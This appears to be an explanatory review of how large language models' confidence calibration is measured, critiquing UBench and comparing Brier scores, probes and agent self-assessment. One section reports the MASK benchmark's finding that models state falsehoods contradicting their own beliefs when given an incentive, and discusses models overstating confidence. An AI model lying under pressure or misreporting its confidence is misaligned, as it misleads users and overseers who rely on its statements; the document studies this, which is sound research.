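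GPT-4's average score can vary considerably without any change to the model. UBench ran this experiment on a random fifth of the questions to save money, and GPT-4's starting score was 26.80, compared with 30.13 in the main ranking at the same prompt and temperature. A score of 26.80 would have placed it third instead of ninth. Its ECE differed by only 0.40 points between the two samples.

### The order of the options

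The 2024 version of the paper included a test that the 2025 version left out. Wang and colleagues reversed the ten options and, in another run, shuffled them. GPT-4's choices shifted with the layout:

| Order of options | Answers at 0–10% | Answers at 90–100% | GPT-4's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (90–100% last) | 34.16% | 53.62% | 30.29 |
| Reversed (0–10% last) | 40.52% | 48.42% | 28.27 |
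| Shuffled (0–10% last) | 46.46% | 40.40% | 24.39 |

GPT-4 chose each of the two extreme bands more often when that band was listed last, and UBench concludes that the model prefers the last option. That preference can't be the only effect, because the 0–10% band came last in both the reversed and shuffled orders but drew six points more in the shuffled one.

Shuffling the options improved GPT-4's average by 5.9 points and worsened GLM4's from 28.92 to 31.18. GLM4 therefore led the 2024 ranking only because the options ran from low to high. With shuffled options, GPT-4 would have beaten it by almost seven points. The 2025 version lists position bias as a limitation but does not measure it again, and its ranking uses the standard order.

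In the standard order, GPT-4 put about 88% of its answers in the lowest and highest confidence bands. Each dataset had about 200 questions, so that left around 24 answers per dataset for the other eight bands, an average of three each.

### Five, ten or twenty bands

To justify using ten bands, Wang and colleagues also tried five and twenty. Ten gave the best average, 18.04, against 20.95 for five and 25.57 for twenty. But they tested only Qwen2.5-7B on SWAG, the dataset where that model got its best ten-band average out of all 24. An unusually good result tends to beat any new run, so the comparison probably favours ten.

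The number of bands also affects the score, because adding bands moves the midpoints of the extreme bands closer to 0% and 100%. A model that knew every answer and always chose an extreme band would be 10 points off with five bands, 5 with ten and 2.5 with twenty. Part of any difference between the three settings therefore comes from the scoring rather than the model.

### Comparison with earlier methods

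Wang's group presents UBench as both a set of questions and a better way to measure uncertainty. To support the second claim, they compared it with four earlier methods on Cosmos QA and SWAG, using three random samples of 100 items each. The methods were Ye and colleagues' conformal prediction approach, Xiong and colleagues' repeated sampling, temperature scaling, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a model several times while randomly switching off parts of its network. Only Xiong's method works on closed models, so it was the only one compared with UBench on those models.

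UBench had the lowest ECE in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on Cosmos QA, its ECE was 7.5, compared with 19.76 for Xiong's method and 31.75 for Ye's. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5 on the same dataset, where UBench scored 25.72 and Xiong's method scored 19.06. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 failed to understand the incorrect candidates and was overconfident about them.

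The temperature scaling baseline may have been at a disadvantage. UBench searched for the best temperature between 0.001 and 5 in at most ten attempts. The best values it found were 4.72 for Llama and 4.96 for Mistral. Both are close to the upper limit, so better values may lie above it.

The larger difficulty is that Xiong's method has the model rate the answer it has just picked, while UBench has it rate an answer it is given.

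An example shows how far this alone can move ECE. Suppose a model is given four-option questions, like those in Cosmos QA and SWAG, and always assigns 95% confidence to one option and 5% to everything else. The option it rates at 95% is correct on 60% of the questions. If it rates its own answers, its confidence is always 95% and its accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is 35.

Now give the same model 300 supplied candidates, half of them correct, with the incorrect ones drawn at random from the wrong options.

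| Band | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 110 | 90 | 81.8% | 13.2 |
| 0–10% | 190 | 60 | 31.6% | 26.6 |

Its ECE is now 21.7. The model's knowledge and overconfidence haven't changed, but its ECE is lower because it now also rates wrong options that it easily rejects. A lower ECE under UBench therefore doesn't show that UBench draws out better confidence estimates. Testing that would require holding the task fixed, for example by having each method rate the same supplied candidates.

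In an appendix, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing how much of UBench's advantage comes from the task. They applied three ways of reading uncertainty from Mistral-7B's internal probabilities to both the UBench prompt and a standard prompt, in which the model sees all the answers and chooses one. On SWAG, ECE was lower with the UBench prompt for two of the methods, falling from 25.07 to 17.76 for one based on the highest probability and from 19.24 to 11.59 for one based on the gap between the top two. It rose from 18.83 to 23.88 for the third, which is based on how spread out the probabilities are. The UBench format can therefore lower ECE even when the confidence figure doesn't come from the model's choice of band, as one would expect if much of the advantage comes from the task.

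UBench saves computation by relying on a single reply, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on open-ended questions, asking repeatedly gives a more stable signal than one self-reported score. Repetition did not always improve calibration, though. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the study suggests that one reply's confidence could already be close to the model's high accuracy, and that a few inconsistent answers were then enough to pull the combined confidence too low.

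## What calibration scores show about honesty and reliability

Calibration depends on how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Honesty depends on whether its statements match what it internally represents, and reliability on whether a user can safely act on its answers. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose four models each answer 100 questions, and each has an internal estimate of how likely every answer is to be correct.

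| Model | Internal estimate | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% on all | 90% on all | 60 | Honest, but badly calibrated |
| Averaging | 90% on half, 30% on the rest | 60% on all | 45 + 15 = 60 | Perfectly calibrated, but not honest |
| Guessing | 25% on all | 25% on all | 25 | Calibrated and honest, but of little use |
| Timid | 80% on all | 80% on all | 99 | Reliable, but badly calibrated |

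The averaging model would get a perfect ECE, although every confidence figure it outputs is 30 points away from its own estimate. UBench could not detect this because it compares confidence only with the answer key.

### Is calibration part of honesty?

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that AI models should be helpful, honest and harmless, and they included calibration under honesty. They said an honest model gives accurate information, expresses an appropriate degree of uncertainty, and does not mislead people about its abilities or the parts of its internal state it can access. There is a good case for including calibration, since someone who presents a guess as a certainty misleads the listener even if the guess turns out to be right.

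*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. It recommends enforcing truthfulness first, partly because this can be checked without deciding what a system believes. It also warns that rewarding honesty alone could produce systems that believe convenient falsehoods. On these definitions, calibration is closer to truthfulness than to honesty, because it also compares what a system says with the world.

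In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each example, they gave the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking it to write a press statement. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

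Among the ten models with listed rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

GPT-4o has the best UBench average but lied in 44.5% of the MASK examples. These results are compatible because UBench gives a model no reason to misstate its confidence. A good UBench score is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has such a reason.

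MASK doesn't settle whether models are honest about their confidence either. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief, so a model that is 60% sure of something but claims to be certain may never count as lying. Researchers could test for this kind of overstatement by asking for a probability in neutral terms, asking again in a setting that rewards sounding sure, such as a sales pitch, and comparing the two answers.

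### Accuracy signals inside the model

Another approach is to look inside a model for its own estimate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on four sets of questions. UBench's ranking includes models with the same names and sizes.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a simple statistical model that estimates a quantity from the point's position along one direction in this space. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked on new questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55% of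 the variation in accuracy, and the second up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite) stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Several different directions can predict the same quantity about equally well, so this result alone is not conclusive. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and these were about as far apart as random sets would be.

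A different measure, which compared two directions in the model's activations, gave less consistent results. The first direction was the average activation for high-confidence cases minus the average for low-confidence cases, and the second was the same difference between high- and low-accuracy cases. The two directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26, when the model only had to rate its confidence. The similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply.

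Miao and Ungar conclude that reasoning interferes with confidence, which seems to contradict UBench, where the instruction to think step by step improved ECE for all three models tested. But Miao and Ungar's combined prompt has the model rate its confidence before it writes its solution, so their experiment does not show what happens when a model reasons first.

They also used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence, shifting the activations on each question to bring it close to the probe's prediction. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this reduced ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Poor calibration in these models therefore doesn't mean that they lack information about their own accuracy.

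This doesn't show that the models are dishonest. The probe is trained on records of which questions the model gets right, and it may pick up information that the model doesn't use when it answers. Similarly, a patient who says they feel fine isn't lying just because a blood test reveals an illness. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that an internal state should count as a belief only if it and the model's other states form a roughly coherent view of the world. Miao and Ungar did not test whether their accuracy signal meets this standard. They describe the gap as a failure to read out a signal that is present, which fits a model with poor access to its own states at least as well as one that misreports them. They also note that larger models may differ.

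### The Brier score

Even without access to a model's internals, a scoring rule can make it costly to state anything other than one's own estimate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose a model's own estimate is that an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, and it states $q$. By its own estimate, it should expect a score of

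$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, so the model gets its best expected score by stating $q = p$, which makes the first term zero. A model that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.2725 if it states 95%. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. The averaging model in the first table already has an ECE of zero, so reporting its real estimates would not improve its ECE, even though it would improve its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15.

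The difference also shows in two models that UBench would score equally. Both rate the same candidate answers, half of which are correct. One assigns 55% to every answer. The other assigns either 95% or 5%, and 90% of the time it gives the high rating to a correct answer or the low rating to an incorrect one.

| | Always 55% | 95% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 5 | 5 |
| AUROC | 50% | 90% |
| Brier score for always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
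| Added for imperfect calibration | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Subtracted for separating correct from incorrect | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.2525 | 0.0925 |

Both models have the same calibration term, so the difference in their Brier scores comes entirely from discrimination. The Brier score therefore doesn't measure calibration alone. A model that answers more questions correctly can get a better score without being better calibrated, and a model that guesses among four options and always assigns 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.1875.

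### Overconfidence in newer models

ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score as its main measure. For this benchmark, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that developers could not train on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations, and another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest have answers that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was correct.

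| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Guessing and always saying 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better by saying 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 however many answers are right. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% of the answers right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their Brier scores were nearly equal, so the volunteer's confidence estimates must have been better to make up for the lower accuracy. But a result from one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

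Some of the scores also reflect how the benchmark handles refusals. If a model declined to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues assigned it a random option at 25% confidence. Most refusals on the book questions were about copyright, so a model could get the score of a well-calibrated guesser for a reason unrelated to uncertainty.

A larger study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), found that calibration depends heavily on question difficulty. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan registered in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test but mostly underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions.

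Michael and colleagues created a task called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the range widened, but not by enough. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 3.7 points compared with 15.0 for the others.

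A calibration score can be misleading when it combines easy and hard questions. Suppose a model always says 80% and is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. On an even mix it is perfectly calibrated, but someone who asks it only hard questions will find it 15 points overconfident. UBench mixes simple arithmetic with exam questions and logic puzzles. Reporting results by dataset only partly solves the problem, because difficulty also varies within each dataset.

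One of the six sets, HaluEval, uses nearly the same format as UBench, and about half of its supplied answers are false. The models were overconfident on this set too, so on average they rated the supplied answers as more likely to be correct than they were.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give probabilities that contradict one another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proposed a set of tests for this, called CoherenceBench. In one test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and stated its confidence each time. Only one answer to a question can be correct, so the probabilities of all the different answers should add up to 1. The totals were off by 5.06 on average because the model gave many mutually exclusive answers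 a probability close to 1.

Another test used questions that take two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Giving a model the first answer can only make the question easier, so its confidence should not fall. When confidence was measured by how often 16 replies agreed, it fell in 31% of cases. Stated confidence fell in only 4.9% of cases, mostly because it was already close to 100% for both versions of the question.

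Agreement among replies may not reflect what a model believes, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge, so the 31% doesn't prove that its beliefs are inconsistent. Sampling noise could also account for some of it. They argue against this because inconsistencies grew with more replies, but the check they report was on differences in wording, not two-step questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' probabilities are seldom exactly consistent, but modest adjustments were usually enough to make them so.

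UBench doesn't test for such contradictions, but many of its source datasets have several options per question. Researchers could present each option separately and check whether the ratings add up to about 100%.

### Long answers and agents

People often ask models for much more than a rating of a short answer. For *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models to questions in science and mathematics. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on expert-level science. After each response, they asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct.

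Among models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence showed no correlation with accuracy. Most of these models gave the same few high confidence figures regardless of the question. Some reasoning models did slightly better. Agreement among ten responses to the same question was well calibrated, though this measure fails when a model keeps making the same mistake.

This seems to conflict with Michael and colleagues, who found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy. The two studies tested different models, and Michael's study included several large commercial ones. In calculating their correlations, Müller and colleagues also gave every non-empty confidence band equal weight, as UBench's ACE does, so a few stray answers could hide a relationship that holds for most of the data.

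Their long responses still end in a short answer that a program can check. But if a report makes thirty factual claims, a reader can't tell from a single confidence figure which ones are doubtful.

Calibration for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as databases, concerns whether the whole task succeeded. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested five models on four sets of tasks, including customer service for an airline and a telephone company. At the end of each run, the model read the record of what it had done and judged whether it had succeeded. The ECE of these judgements ranged from 5 to 56 points, depending on the model, the tasks and how the model was asked. In most cases, self-assessment was still the best of the methods that need little computation.

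A model's accuracy did not predict how well it could judge its own work. On the airline tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded 74% of the time. When Bouchard and Chauhan used the probability each model assigned to the word "True" as its confidence, the AUROC was 66% for MiniMax-M3 and 36% for Qwen3.5-9B, which is worse than chance. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks. The models also made these judgements after the agent had finished, too late to prevent a wrong booking or refund.

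### When to send an answer to a person

A model's confidence can help decide which answers a person should check. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that refers uncertain diagnoses to a specialist.

If a check costs $5 and an uncorrected error costs $50, a check is worth paying for when the chance of error is above 10%, so the system should refer every answer with less than 90% confidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 860 of them correct, and the person who checks them catches every error. The cost depends on how the model expresses its confidence:

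| Stated confidence | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 700 answers, 65% on 300 | 300 | 35 | $3,250 |
| 86% on all | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |
| 95% on all | 0 | 140 | $7,000 |

The confidence in the first two rows is perfectly calibrated, but only the first row saves the person any work. If the person can check only a fixed number of answers, calibration matters even less, because the system only needs to rank the answers from least to most likely to be correct.

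A developer could apply this idea to UBench's format by having one model rate another's answers, but a threshold based on UBench results could be badly wrong. About half of UBench's candidates seem to be incorrect, while a good chatbot may be right 90% of the time. Suppose the model that says 95% or 5% still rates 90% of correct answers at 95% and 90% of incorrect answers at 5%. Out of 100 chatbot answers, 90 are correct, and it rates 81 of these at 95% and nine at 5%. Of the ten incorrect answers, it rates one at 95% and nine at 5%, so half of the answers it rates at 5% are correct.

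Half of the answers the chatbot rates at 5% are now correct. Its AUROC is still 90%, so it picks out the answers most in need of a check just as well as before, but the developer would have to test a sample of its answers to learn how often those with each rating are correct.
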